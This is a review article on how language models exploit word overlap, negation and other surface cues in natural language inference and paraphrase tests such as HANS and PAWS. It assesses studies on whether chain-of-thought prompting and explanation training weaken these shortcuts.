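# Word-overlap and other classic shortcuts in language-understanding tests under chain-of-thought prompting

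## The shortcuts and the tests built to catch them

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another sentence, the hypothesis, true, false or neither. Researchers have used it as a compact test of language understanding since the mid-2000s, reasoning that a system that judged every pair correctly would have to handle negation, word order, quantities and a fair amount of world knowledge. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups found that the leading systems got much of their score from surface features, such as words common to both sentences or the presence of "not". These groups built test sets in which the surface feature points to the wrong answer. Researchers now use the same test sets to study whether large language models still depend on such cues, and whether writing out their reasoning before answering helps.

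An NLI item carries one of three labels. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reprints the example given to the people who wrote sentences for the Stanford NLI dataset (SNLI, 2015). The premise is "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment because dogs are animals and a field is outdoors, so the premise makes it true. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because the dogs could be puppies chasing a stick but need not be. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction because the same dogs cannot be doing both at once. Some tests merge contradiction and neutral into a single label, non-entailment.

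### How a cue becomes a shortcut

Most NLI training data come from crowd workers, people paid online by the task. For SNLI, which has about 550,000 pairs, each worker saw a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Workers followed the same procedure for MNLI, the large dataset that supplies most of the training data and solved examples in this field, with premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres.

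People who write many such sentences for pay develop habits, and Gururangan and colleagues found several of them by counting words. For an entailment, workers often deleted words from the premise or replaced a specific word with a general one ("dog" with "animal"). For a neutral hypothesis, they added a purpose or a cause. For a contradiction, they used "nobody", "no" or "never", or described the person in the photo as asleep, which rules out almost any activity. The instructions may have caused some of these habits, since the example with the two dogs already contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause.

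Each habit leaves a statistical trace that a model trained on the data can exploit. In SNLI, 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Because the three labels are about equally common, about 96% of hypotheses with no new words are entailed. A model can therefore predict entailment very accurately for these hypotheses just by checking for new words, even though this is a bad rule of inference. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a "shortcut" as a decision rule like this one, which does well on standard benchmarks and fails under harder conditions.

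Only counterexamples in the training data could teach a model that a shortcut is unreliable, and there are few. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) defined three heuristics, or rules of thumb, that a model might learn, and counted how many MNLI training pairs support each one and how many contradict it.

| Heuristic | Answers "entailment" when the hypothesis… | MNLI pairs in agreement | MNLI pairs against | A pair on which it fails |
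|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | 2,158 | 261 | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | is a contiguous stretch of the premise | 1,274 | 72 | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical phrase of the premise | 1,004 | 58 | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. |

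The heuristics are nested because every complete phrase in the premise is a contiguous stretch of it, and every contiguous stretch uses only the premise's words. Each row of the table therefore includes the counts of the rows below it.

Of the 261 counterexamples to the overlap rule, 133 have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those by learning a second crude rule, about negation, while keeping the overlap rule. That leaves 128 counterexamples in a training set of 392,702 pairs.

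### How HANS works

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether models had learned these rules. For each heuristic, they wrote ten sentence templates, five in which the heuristic gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. They filled each template with 1,000 combinations of words, producing 10,000 items per heuristic and 30,000 in all. Word overlap predicts the right answer in exactly half of them.

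One lexical-overlap template pairs a passive premise, "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer", with an active hypothesis, "The actor encouraged the lawyer". Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, but the roles are swapped, so the label is non-entailment. A companion template uses the same kind of premise but keeps the roles correct, so the hypothesis "The lawyer encouraged the actor" is entailed. A model that only compares vocabularies cannot distinguish the two hypotheses. In the constituent templates, the label depends on a single word. "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" entails that the banker ran, but replacing "because" with "unless" removes the entailment. Similarly, "Certainly the lawyers resigned" entails that they resigned, but "Probably the lawyers resigned" does not.

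Several controls limit the possible explanations for a wrong answer. Items that test a broad heuristic never also fit a narrower one, so no hypothesis in the lexical-overlap items is a contiguous stretch of its premise. Nearly any noun in the vocabulary can sensibly be the subject or object of any verb, so a model can't score well just by rejecting absurd hypotheses. Where a template depends on a verb's grammar (one can believe a lawyer, or believe that the lawyer saw somebody), McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant construction.

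HANS has two labels where MNLI has three, because the distinction between neutral and contradiction is unclear on these items. If the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, which suggests "neutral". But a reader will normally infer that the actor did not, which suggests "contradiction". For models trained on three labels, McCoy and colleagues took the highest-scoring label and counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment.

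### Reading a split score

Results on HANS come in two halves, accuracy on the entailment items and accuracy on the non-entailment items, and neither half means much alone. Consider a program that answers "entailment" to everything. It scores 100% on one half and 0% on the other. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two:

balanced accuracy = (accuracy on entailment items + accuracy on non-entailment items) / 2

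The program gets 50%, as does one that always answers "non-entailment". A program that picks "entailment" at random with any fixed probability also averages 50%, because whatever it gains on one half it loses on the other. The two halves of HANS are equal in size, so balanced accuracy over the whole set is the same as ordinary accuracy. On unbalanced test sets, the two can differ greatly.

Reporting the two halves separately also makes it easier to interpret a change in either one. Suppose a new prompt moves a model's accuracy from 95% to 75% on entailment items and from 16% to 36% on non-entailment items. Accuracy on the non-entailment items, which are designed to trip the model up, has more than doubled, but balanced accuracy is still 55.5%. The model answers "non-entailment" more often, and on this evidence it separates the two kinds of item no better than before. A tendency to favour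 one label regardless of the item's content is called answer bias.

### What the models of 2019 did

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. Three were specialised NLI systems: DA, which ignores word order; ESIM, which processes the words in sequence; and SPINN, which receives each sentence with its grammatical structure already marked. The fourth was BERT, the Google language model that led the field at the time. BERT had already learned from a large body of general text before its further training, or fine-tuning, on MNLI. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The entailment column averages over the three heuristics, and the last column gives the resulting balanced accuracy.

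| Model | MNLI test set | HANS, entailment | Non-entailment: overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent | HANS, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| ESIM | 77 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| SPINN | 67 | 95 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 51 |
| BERT | 84 | 97 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 55 |

These are nearly the scores of a program that always answers "entailment". The same models did far better than chance on MNLI, so they had learned something, but not the difference between who paid and who got paid. People make mistakes on HANS items too, but about equally often on both labels, which suggests they aren't following an overlap rule.

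The evidence is mixed on whether the fault lay in the models or in their training data. SPINN, which has grammar built in, did somewhat better than DA and ESIM on subsequence and constituent items after training on the same pairs, so MNLI must contain some signal against the heuristics that such a model can use. BERT's results point to the data instead, because it got 0% on the items that swap subject and object ("The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators"), although earlier work had found that the same pretrained model handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT most likely had the grammatical information but that training on MNLI had not taught it to use that information for inference. If they are right, BERT failed mainly because it didn't use information it had, and a different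 way of getting an answer from a model might avoid that failure.

Retraining supported the view that the training data was to blame. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its size, and BERT and ESIM then scored essentially 100% on every part of HANS. But those scores overstate what the models had learned. When the passives among the added pairs were all non-entailed, BERT scored 0% on entailed passives. When they were all entailed, it scored 0% on non-entailed passives. In both cases BERT seems to have replaced one shortcut with another by giving every passive premise the same label.

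There is a further reason for caution about any single HANS score. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples. On ordinary MNLI items they were almost indistinguishable, all between 83.6% and 84.8%. On the non-entailed lexical-overlap items of HANS they ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. The spread differed by template:

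| Construction | Example (non-entailment) | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist. / The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. / The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. / The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
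| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. / The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

A gap of 30 points between two models in this category could therefore be luck. Other results were consistent across copies, with none scoring above 4% on the passives and all scoring between 1% and 14% on the subsequence items. BERT had little more than 100 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so its 2019 scores shouldn't be taken to describe models a thousand times that size, but the warning about single runs is still relevant.

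### Cues other than overlap

HANS covers structural cues. Three other lines of work from 2018 and 2019 cover cues in the hypothesis that give away the label, negation, and word overlap outside NLI.

The simplest way to look for giveaways is to hide the premise. Without it the task makes no sense, so a classifier that sees only hypotheses ought to do no better than one that always picks the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues trained an off-the-shelf text classifier this way, and it labelled 67% of SNLI correctly and 52–54% of MNLI, where the most common label would have given 34–35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, found much the same with a neural model (69% and about 55%) and extended the check to ten datasets, on six of which the hypothesis-only model beat the most common label. They also measured how far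 single words give the label away, with

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word).

In their SNLI figures, "Nobody" occurs 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" occurs 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions.

The existence of a cue does not prove that full models, which see both sentences, use it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split each test set into "easy" items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models fell from 93% on the easy part of SNLI to 73% on the hard part, and from 88% to 64% on MNLI. This is good evidence that the models rely on the cues, but Gururangan and colleagues point out that the hard items still contain cues, some of them reversed. For example, once the contradictions that contain "no" are removed, the word appears mostly in neutral and entailed items.

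Hypotheses written by language models also contain these cues, as those written by crowd workers do. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI's own evaluation items and 88% on items that GPT-4 had written. The old cue words also persist wherever SNLI is used. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are still the top signs of contradiction for a hypothesis-only model.

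Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) built a test for the negation shortcut in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. They first examined a sample of errors by a leading MNLI model and attributed 29% of them to word overlap and 13% to negation words. For the negation test, they appended "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in the MNLI development set. The added phrase is always true, so it puts a "not" in every item without changing the correct label. The accuracy of six models fell by about 23 percentage points on average.

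Naik and colleagues found that the additional errors were wrong answers of "neutral", so the word "not" had not pushed the models towards "contradiction". Their companion test helps to explain this. They appended "and true is true", which has no negation word, and accuracy still fell by about 17 points on average. Most of the damage seems to come from padding the hypothesis with words that are absent from the premise, which lowers the overlap. The negation word itself may account for only the remaining six points or so. Measuring the negation-word cue with this test therefore requires running the companion test as well.

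*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) addresses the overlap problem in paraphrase detection, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" use identical words but differ in meaning, and existing datasets rarely included such pairs labeled "not a paraphrase". Among 400,000 question pairs from Quora, only about 1,000 used exactly the same words, and 80% of those were paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues produced 108,463 pairs with high overlap, some by swapping words within a sentence ("Can a bad person become good?" / "Can a good person become bad?") and others by translating sentences into German and back. Human raters then judged the pairs.

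BERT, trained on the Quora pairs, scored 90.5% on ordinary Quora items but 33.5% on the Quora part of PAWS. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so BERT did barely better than a program that calls every pair a paraphrase. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training raised its score to 85%. Balanced accuracy matters on a set this uneven because a program that always answered "not a paraphrase" would get about 69% by ordinary accuracy, twice BERT's original score, but 50% by balanced accuracy.

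*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tests much larger models on NLI datasets that involve metaphor and finds that accuracy still tends to be lower where premise and hypothesis share fewer words. Sentences there also tend to be longer, so the comparison cannot isolate overlap as the cause. It also includes no HANS-style items on which overlap misleads.

### From training to prompting

All the models of 2018 and 2019 learned the task from hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs. A large language model can attempt it with no further training, using only a prompt, which is the text a user gives it. A zero-shot prompt contains the instruction and the item to judge. A few-shot prompt adds some solved examples, called demonstrations, before the item.

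*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) changed how people used such models by adding a few steps of reasoning between the question and the answer of each demonstration. The model then wrote its own steps before answering. For a question about a boy who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, an ordinary demonstration would give only the answer, 11. The paper's demonstration first worked out that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. This method is called few-shot chain-of-thought prompting. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) reported large gains without any demonstrations, from adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Many recent models also have a thinking mode, in which they have been trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, whether or not they are prompted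 to.

For the actor and lawyer pair, a zero-shot prompt would contain the two sentences and a request for a label. A few-shot prompt would add several solved pairs, typically from MNLI. A chain-of-thought version would also put a short argument before the label in each solved pair, for instance that the person named after "by" in a passive sentence performs the action.

When Wei and colleagues had a model write a row of dots in place of its reasoning steps, or give its reasoning only after the answer, its accuracy on arithmetic was about the same as with no reasoning. So the benefit of written reasoning came from the content of the steps and from their position before the answer. It appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters, while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with ordinary prompts. It was largest on problems with several steps and tiny or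 negative on one-step problems. A HANS item arguably takes one or two steps, so success at arithmetic is a poor guide to whether written reasoning helps with word overlap.

Prompting also changes where a shortcut can come from. Song and colleagues distinguish "instinctive" shortcuts, which a model has from its training regardless of the prompt, from "acquired" ones, which it picks up from the demonstrations. They list overlap and negation words as acquired shortcuts. Demonstrations from MNLI can contain the same cues that HANS tests for, so if a model does worse on HANS with these demonstrations than without them, the prompt may be the cause. If a model fails zero-shot, the remaining explanations are its training or a standing preference for one of the labels.

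## The case that step-by-step reasoning weakens shortcuts

In the earlier example, the premise is "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The actor encouraged the lawyer". A model that must reply with one word picks its label straight after reading the pair, and it may rely on the shared words alone. A model that reasons in writing will probably start by restating the premise, for instance that the lawyer did the encouraging. It picks its label after writing this restatement, which conflicts with the hypothesis. Researchers who think written reasoning weakens shortcuts expect this to happen generally, because writing out who did what to whom makes a model process structure that a one-word answer lets it skip.

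The argument fits McCoy and colleagues' conclusion that BERT seemed to have the grammatical information it needed but failed to use it. If large models are in the same position, reasoning only has to help them use the grammatical information they already have. Accuracy on the non-entailed HANS items should then rise without a matching loss on the entailed ones, and the gain should vanish if the reasoning text is unrelated to the item.

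### The Shortcut Suite

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of this idea. Their Shortcut Suite has a Standard set of 3,000 MNLI pairs and six sets that each target one shortcut. Three of the six come from HANS, one for each of its heuristics, and each has 3,000 items split equally between the two labels. The other three alter the Standard pairs in ways that should not change the right answer. The Negation set adds a true phrase such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis, the Position set pads the pair with five repetitions of a phrase like "red is red", and the Style set rewrites the premise in biblical English.

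Yuan and colleagues tested eight models, all from 2023, on these sets with four kinds of prompt. The zero-shot prompt asked for a label, and the few-shot prompt added three random MNLI pairs as demonstrations. The zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt began "Let's think step by step" and asked for a numbered analysis followed by a label. The few-shot chain-of-thought prompt added demonstrations with analyses written by GPT-4. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent on the non-entailed HANS items, first without written reasoning and then with it.

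| Model | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 73.5 → 61.3 | 80.0 → 94.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 97.7 → 94.6 | 48.6 → 56.3 | 47.2 → 58.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 83.8 → 77.3 | 58.3 → 59.3 | 40.2 → 35.3 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 40.7 → 69.7 | 53.8 → 44.7 | 34.9 → 25.3 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 42.2 → 74.6 | 6.0 → 56.8 | 0.8 → 41.7 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 40.0 → 46.0 | 46.4 → 42.1 | 25.4 → 34.1 |
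| Mistral-7B | 96.2 → 94.7 | 73.9 → 63.5 | 75.9 → 58.4 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 41.7 → 32.0 | 25.5 → 24.8 | 14.6 → 28.0 |

The most notable gains are in the last column, on the items that most models found hardest. GPT-4's score rose from 80.0% to 94.0%, and LLaMA2-13B's from 0.8% to 41.7%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the reasoning prompt promotes "in-depth inference" and so reduces reliance on spurious cues.

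GPT-4's gain is better evidence than LLaMA2-13B's. GPT-4 lost less than a point on the entailed constituent items, so it got better at telling entailed from non-entailed items. LLaMA2-13B fell from 95.9% to 53.9% on the entailed items, so its balanced accuracy was about 48% with or without reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues also write that most models gain significantly on all the datasets when they reason. The zero-shot HANS results don't support a claim that broad. Reasoning raised 11 of the 24 scores in the table, lowered 12 and left one unchanged. The evidence for the claim is stronger when both prompts contain demonstrations, with reasoning raising 16 of the 24 scores.

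Some of those few-shot gains are very large. On the non-entailed overlap items, the three LLaMA2 models, from smallest to largest, scored 75.3%, 48.5% and 3.6% without reasoning. With reasoning they scored 34.9%, 51.1% and 66.2%, so the largest model went from worst to best. Yuan and colleagues infer that the larger models understand meaning better but need a suitable prompt to use that understanding. This is close to what the argument predicts, although part of the recovery must come from undoing harm done by the MNLI demonstrations.

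Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning sometimes lowered scores. On the Standard set, GPT-4 dropped from 85.6% to 81.3% and Gemini-Pro from 76.2% to 72.7%, and both also scored lower on the overlap items. Yuan and colleagues suggest that strong models can already handle such simple items, so reasoning doesn't help. That is plausible for overlap, where GPT-4 had a perfect score on the non-entailed half without reasoning. It does not explain the subsequence items, where reasoning raised GPT-4's error rate on the non-entailed half from a quarter to well over a third. They also report that demonstrations often failed to help, and that reasoning with demonstrations was in several cases worse than reasoning without them. They attribute this to biases that the models pick up from the examples.

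The Position set supports the argument better than most of the HANS results do, though the paper emphasizes it less. When GPT-4 answered directly, padding lowered its score by about 18 points, from 85.6% on the Standard set to 67.4%. When it reasoned step by step, the drop was only six points, from 81.3% to 75.2%. Reasoning lowered GPT-4's score on the Standard set and raised it on the padded items, so general improvement can't explain the narrower gap. Gemini-Pro's gap also shrank, from 20 points to about 15.

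Yuan and colleagues also tested paraphrase detection, but only with the zero-shot prompt. All eight models did worse on PAWS, the set of word-scrambled sentence pairs, than on ordinary Quora questions. GPT-4 fell from 73.7% to 64.2% and Gemini-Pro from 75.9% to 47.4%. The models also labeled more pairs as duplicates on PAWS. The shortcut affects more than NLI, but we can't tell from these runs whether reasoning would have reduced it.

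### What the models wrote

Because the models wrote out their reasoning, Yuan and colleagues could look at where it went wrong. They sort the errors into three types.

In "distraction", irrelevant text keeps the model from using the relevant part. Given a premise that repeats "red is red" five times before "Look, there's a legend here", one model described the premise as a series of repetitions and found no connection with a hypothesis about a well-known hero. In "logical fallacy", the model oversimplifies. From "The judge knew the lawyer thanked the actor", it inferred that the judge knew the lawyer, so its written reasoning followed the subsequence heuristic.

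The remaining type, "disguised comprehension", is a misreading that replaces one meaning with another. The premise of the paper's example is "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers", and the hypothesis is "The managers introduced the bankers". The model restated the premise as

> some doctors believed that the managers introduced the bankers

and concluded that the hypothesis was true. It had moved "that" to the other side of "believed", which makes the managers the ones who do the introducing. Then it gave "neutral" as its answer. On HANS, "neutral" counts as non-entailment, which is the correct label here, so a scorer that reads only the label would mark this item right. The restating step, on which the whole argument rests, failed, and the answer came out right anyway.

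How often does that happen? Yuan and colleagues tried to measure the quality of the explanations automatically. One score, semantic fidelity, is the similarity between BERT's numerical representations of the prompt and of the model's output. The other, internal consistency, uses a separate NLI model as a judge. The judge estimates, for every pair of steps in an explanation (the final answer counts as a step), the probability that one contradicts the other:

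consistency = 0 if any pair has a contradiction probability above 1/3, and 1 otherwise.

The reported figure is the average over all explanations, and an overall quality score averages fidelity and consistency. Most models scored above 85% on fidelity but below 50% on consistency. Yuan and colleagues conclude from this that more than half of the responses contradict themselves.

GPT-4's results cast doubt on that conclusion. When it reasoned, it labelled 100% of the non-entailed overlap items correctly, yet only 11.3% of its explanations counted as consistent. A simpler explanation than incoherent reasoning in nearly nine cases out of ten is that the judge marked sound explanations as inconsistent. A good analysis of such an item includes two incompatible statements, such as that the lawyer encouraged the actor and that the actor encouraged the lawyer, and a judge that looks for contradictions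 between steps will tend to flag them. In line with this, all eight models scored lower on consistency for the non-entailed overlap items than for the entailed ones.

The rule is also strict, because a single flagged pair fails the whole explanation, and an explanation with five steps and an answer contains 15 pairs. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of pairs, independently, more than half of consistent explanations of that length would fail. The judge is also an NLI model, the kind of system whose shortcuts HANS was designed to expose.

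The published scores also contain errors. One overall quality score for LLaMA2-70B is 126.8 on a scale that ends at 100, apparently because somebody added the two components instead of averaging them. Four consecutive consistency values for Gemini-Pro are identical to those for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The scores are therefore poor evidence either that the models reasoned badly or that good reasoning produced the gains.

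### Training models to explain

Before prompting became the usual method, researchers tested a version of the same idea by training models to write explanations. Zhou and Tan (2021) did this on HANS in *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They wrote a matching explanation for each HANS template. For a premise about "the scientists that talked", for example, the explanation is that the scientists that talked are still the scientists. They trained one copy of BERT to generate these explanations from one to 16 examples per template. A second copy then predicted a label from the sentence pair and the generated explanation.

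BERT did worse with the generated explanations than when it learned from the labels alone, both on familiar templates and words and on new ones. The explanations scored well on a standard measure of word overlap with the correct text, but they often described the wrong people. When the items used unfamiliar words, 99% of the explanations mentioned people or places that appeared in neither sentence. For a premise about chaplains, a singer and an author, BERT wrote about psychologists, a musician and some strategists.

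Zhou and Tan also fed the classifier the correct explanations, and its accuracy rose drastically, but the experiment can't show whether the reasoning in those explanations helped. They include the phrase "we do not know" only when the label is non-entailment, so a classifier could learn to look for that phrase and ignore everything else. If the reasoning did help, the result would suggest that BERT was too weak to produce good explanations itself.

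*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) bears on a related assumption, that a model will use sentence structure once it is explicit. The paper trains models on graphs of who did what to whom instead of on sentences, and finds that on HANS these models answer "entailment" even more often than models trained on text. (At one point the paper gives the opposite label for the 98% of answers concerned, which looks like a slip.) The paper suggests that the models may have learned to match names that occur in both graphs, much as other models match words. These models were given the structure and did no written reasoning, so the result doesn't refute the argument, but it does suggest that spelling out the roles is not enough.

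Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023) obtained much better results with larger models in *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?* Despite the title, they fine-tuned their models rather than just prompting them. They used pairs for which people had written explanations and trained the models to produce outputs of the form "No it is neutral because…". On ANLI, a dataset of pairs that human annotators wrote to fool existing models, the three-billion-parameter T5-3B improved on all three parts, from 74.9% to 81.8%, from 58.9% to 72.5% and from 57.9% to 74.8%. On the "hard" SNLI items, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, it improved from 84.0% to 89.7%.

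In these outputs the label comes before the explanation, so the explanation cannot guide the answer, and any benefit must come from what the model learned during training. The paper is therefore weak evidence for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the reasoning comes first. Wei and colleagues found no gain on arithmetic when the reasoning came after the answer.

Kavumba and colleagues propose that training on explanations weakens the link between single words and labels. Their main evidence is a test in which they removed the premise and gave T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, only the hypothesis. T0 still got 63.7% of the items right after training on labels alone, but only 33.1% after training with explanations, which is about chance for three labels. When given both sentences, the version trained with explanations was more accurate (90.9% against 87.2%).

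The difference is striking, but a score at chance might also mean that a model trained to explain a pair breaks down when half the pair is missing. One of the paper's controls shows that this kind of breakdown can happen. When Kavumba and colleagues replaced the explanations in the training data with random words, accuracy fell to 0%. Random guessing among three labels would score about 33%, so that model had probably stopped producing usable labels.

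They also measured how strongly particular hypothesis words, such as "frowning", are associated with particular outputs in the training data, and found that the association almost disappears once the outputs include explanations. But the pairs and their labels are the same in both cases, so the drop shows only that the label has become a small part of a longer text, not what the model learned.

On HANS the results point in both directions. The scores are accuracies in per cent, before and after adding explanations to the training:

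| Model | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large (400 million parameters) | 85.0 → 90.2 | 27.3 → 63.7 | 22.4 → 63.8 |
| T5-Large (770 million) | 82.9 → 81.3 | 35.6 → 27.6 | 19.6 → 9.9 |
| T5-3B (3 billion) | 94.2 → 94.2 | 46.3 → 30.3 | 38.6 → 17.1 |
| T0 (11 billion) | 97.9 → 95.9 | 20.5 → 37.9 | 24.3 → 53.9 |

On the subsequence and constituent items, BART-Large and T0 improved a lot, but both T5 models got worse. Kavumba and colleagues say they don't know why. The scores almost certainly cover only the non-entailed items, because the smallest T5 model got 0% on all three parts, and always giving the same answer would score 50% on the full set. If so, a stronger preference for "non-entailment" could have produced the gains, and the published figures can't rule this out.

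### Explanations in the demonstrations

Prompting studies put the reasoning back in front of the answer. He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, gave five models eight demonstrations each, drawn from SNLI, and compared plain demonstrations with demonstrations that came with an explanation. The models then wrote an explanation of their own for each new item. In one condition the explanations in the prompt were human-written. In another GPT-3.5 had written them, after seeing the correct label and three human examples. HANS accuracy in per cent, averaged over four draws of demonstrations:

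| Model | No explanations | Human-written | Machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 54.0 | 56.0 | 58.2 |
| Zephyr 7B | 71.0 | 64.3 | 77.4 |
| Vicuna 30B | 69.4 | 62.9 | 74.5 |
| Llama2 70B | 65.7 | 65.2 | 73.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 72.4 | 71.0 | 76.0 |

Machine-written explanations raised all five models' scores on HANS by between about four and eight points. They also raised all five scores on PAWS, though only slightly for Vicuna. The HANS scores are accuracies over both halves of the test, so a model couldn't have improved just by gaining as many correct answers on non-entailed items as it lost on entailed ones, as LLaMA2-13B did in the Shortcut Suite. The gains are modest, and some are unstable. Llama2's HANS score with machine-written explanations had a standard deviation of 8.5 points across the four draws, which is larger than its gain.

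The human-written explanations lowered the HANS score of every model except Mistral. He and colleagues traced this to models copying SNLI's annotators, who often justified a label by joining the two sentences with "if" and "then". For the premise "None of them supported her" and the hypothesis "One of them supported her", Zephyr wrote that if none of them supported her, then one of them did not. With the machine-written demonstrations, it wrote that the hypothesis contradicts the premise. When GPT-3.5 wrote its explanations without human examples, they were longer and often inconsistent, and four of the five models did worse on average than with no explanations. Asking GPT-3.5 for shorter explanations fixed most of this for the three models on which He and colleagues tried it.

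To check whether any extra text would have had the same effect, they also shuffled the explanations among the demonstrations, so that each pair came with a justification of some other pair. GPT-3.5 then did much worse than with no explanations. The argument from structure predicts this result, which is the best evidence in the paper that the content of the explanations matters. However, misleading explanations could do harm even if correct ones helped for some reason other than their content.

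Explanations raised GPT-3.5's average over the seven adversarial NLI sets, which include HANS, from 61.4% to 69.8%. Picking the demonstrations most relevant to each new item slightly lowered that average, to 59.5%, although it raised the model's SNLI score from 71.9% to 77.4%. Still, He and colleagues advise against treating the generated explanations as faithful accounts of how the models reach their answers.

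A single explanation has an obvious weakness, which is that a model may settle on a label because of the shared words and then write a justification for it. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, address this by having the model argue for every label before choosing. With *x* for the sentence pair, *y* for the label and *r* for a piece of reasoning, the usual method writes one *r* and picks the *y* with the highest p(*y* | *r*, *x*). Theirs writes a separate *r* for entailment, neutral and contradiction and picks the *y* with the highest

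p(*y* | *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃, *x*).

The demonstrations show the model how to argue for the wrong labels as well as the right one, using example arguments written by GPT-4o. A model that leans towards "entailment" because of word overlap must therefore also write the best case against it. Honda and Oka tested five models from 2024 and early 2025 with eight demonstrations each. The table gives accuracy in per cent with no explanations, with one explanation, and with an explanation for every label.

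| Model | HANS: none | HANS: one | HANS: every label | PAWS: none | PAWS: one | PAWS: every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1 | 86.4 | 88.9 | 65.2 | 63.8 | 70.9 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 86.9 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 69.8 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 73.1 | 78.3 | 85.4 | 58.1 | 56.3 | 66.4 |
| Phi-4-14B | 81.0 | 84.1 | 84.5 | 69.5 | 68.2 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 74.7 | 78.5 | 81.7 | 48.6 | 46.6 | 42.0 |

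Gemini-2.0-Flash gained 12 points on HANS, the largest improvement of the five. The two models that started highest hardly changed, and GPT-4o's changes are smaller than the variation between draws of demonstrations. By 2024 the best models were getting nearly nine in ten HANS items right without written reasoning, so reasoning had less room to raise their scores. GPT-4o did gain on the three parts of ANLI, which is harder, going from 70.7%, 61.1% and 61.6% without explanations to 77.4%, 67.6% and 67.7% with an explanation for every label. This fits the suggestion by Yuan and colleagues that reasoning helps when the items are difficult for the model. But ANLI items often require arithmetic with dates or combining several facts, so the gain may not come from resisting a shortcut.

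On PAWS, which is closer to HANS in what it tests, a single explanation lowered the scores of all five models. Only arguing for both answers helped, and it raised the scores of four models. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning text from its much larger R1 model. It gained seven points on HANS but lost nearly seven on PAWS. Honda and Oka think their method needs a model that can already reason well, and this model was the weakest of the five on most of the datasets.

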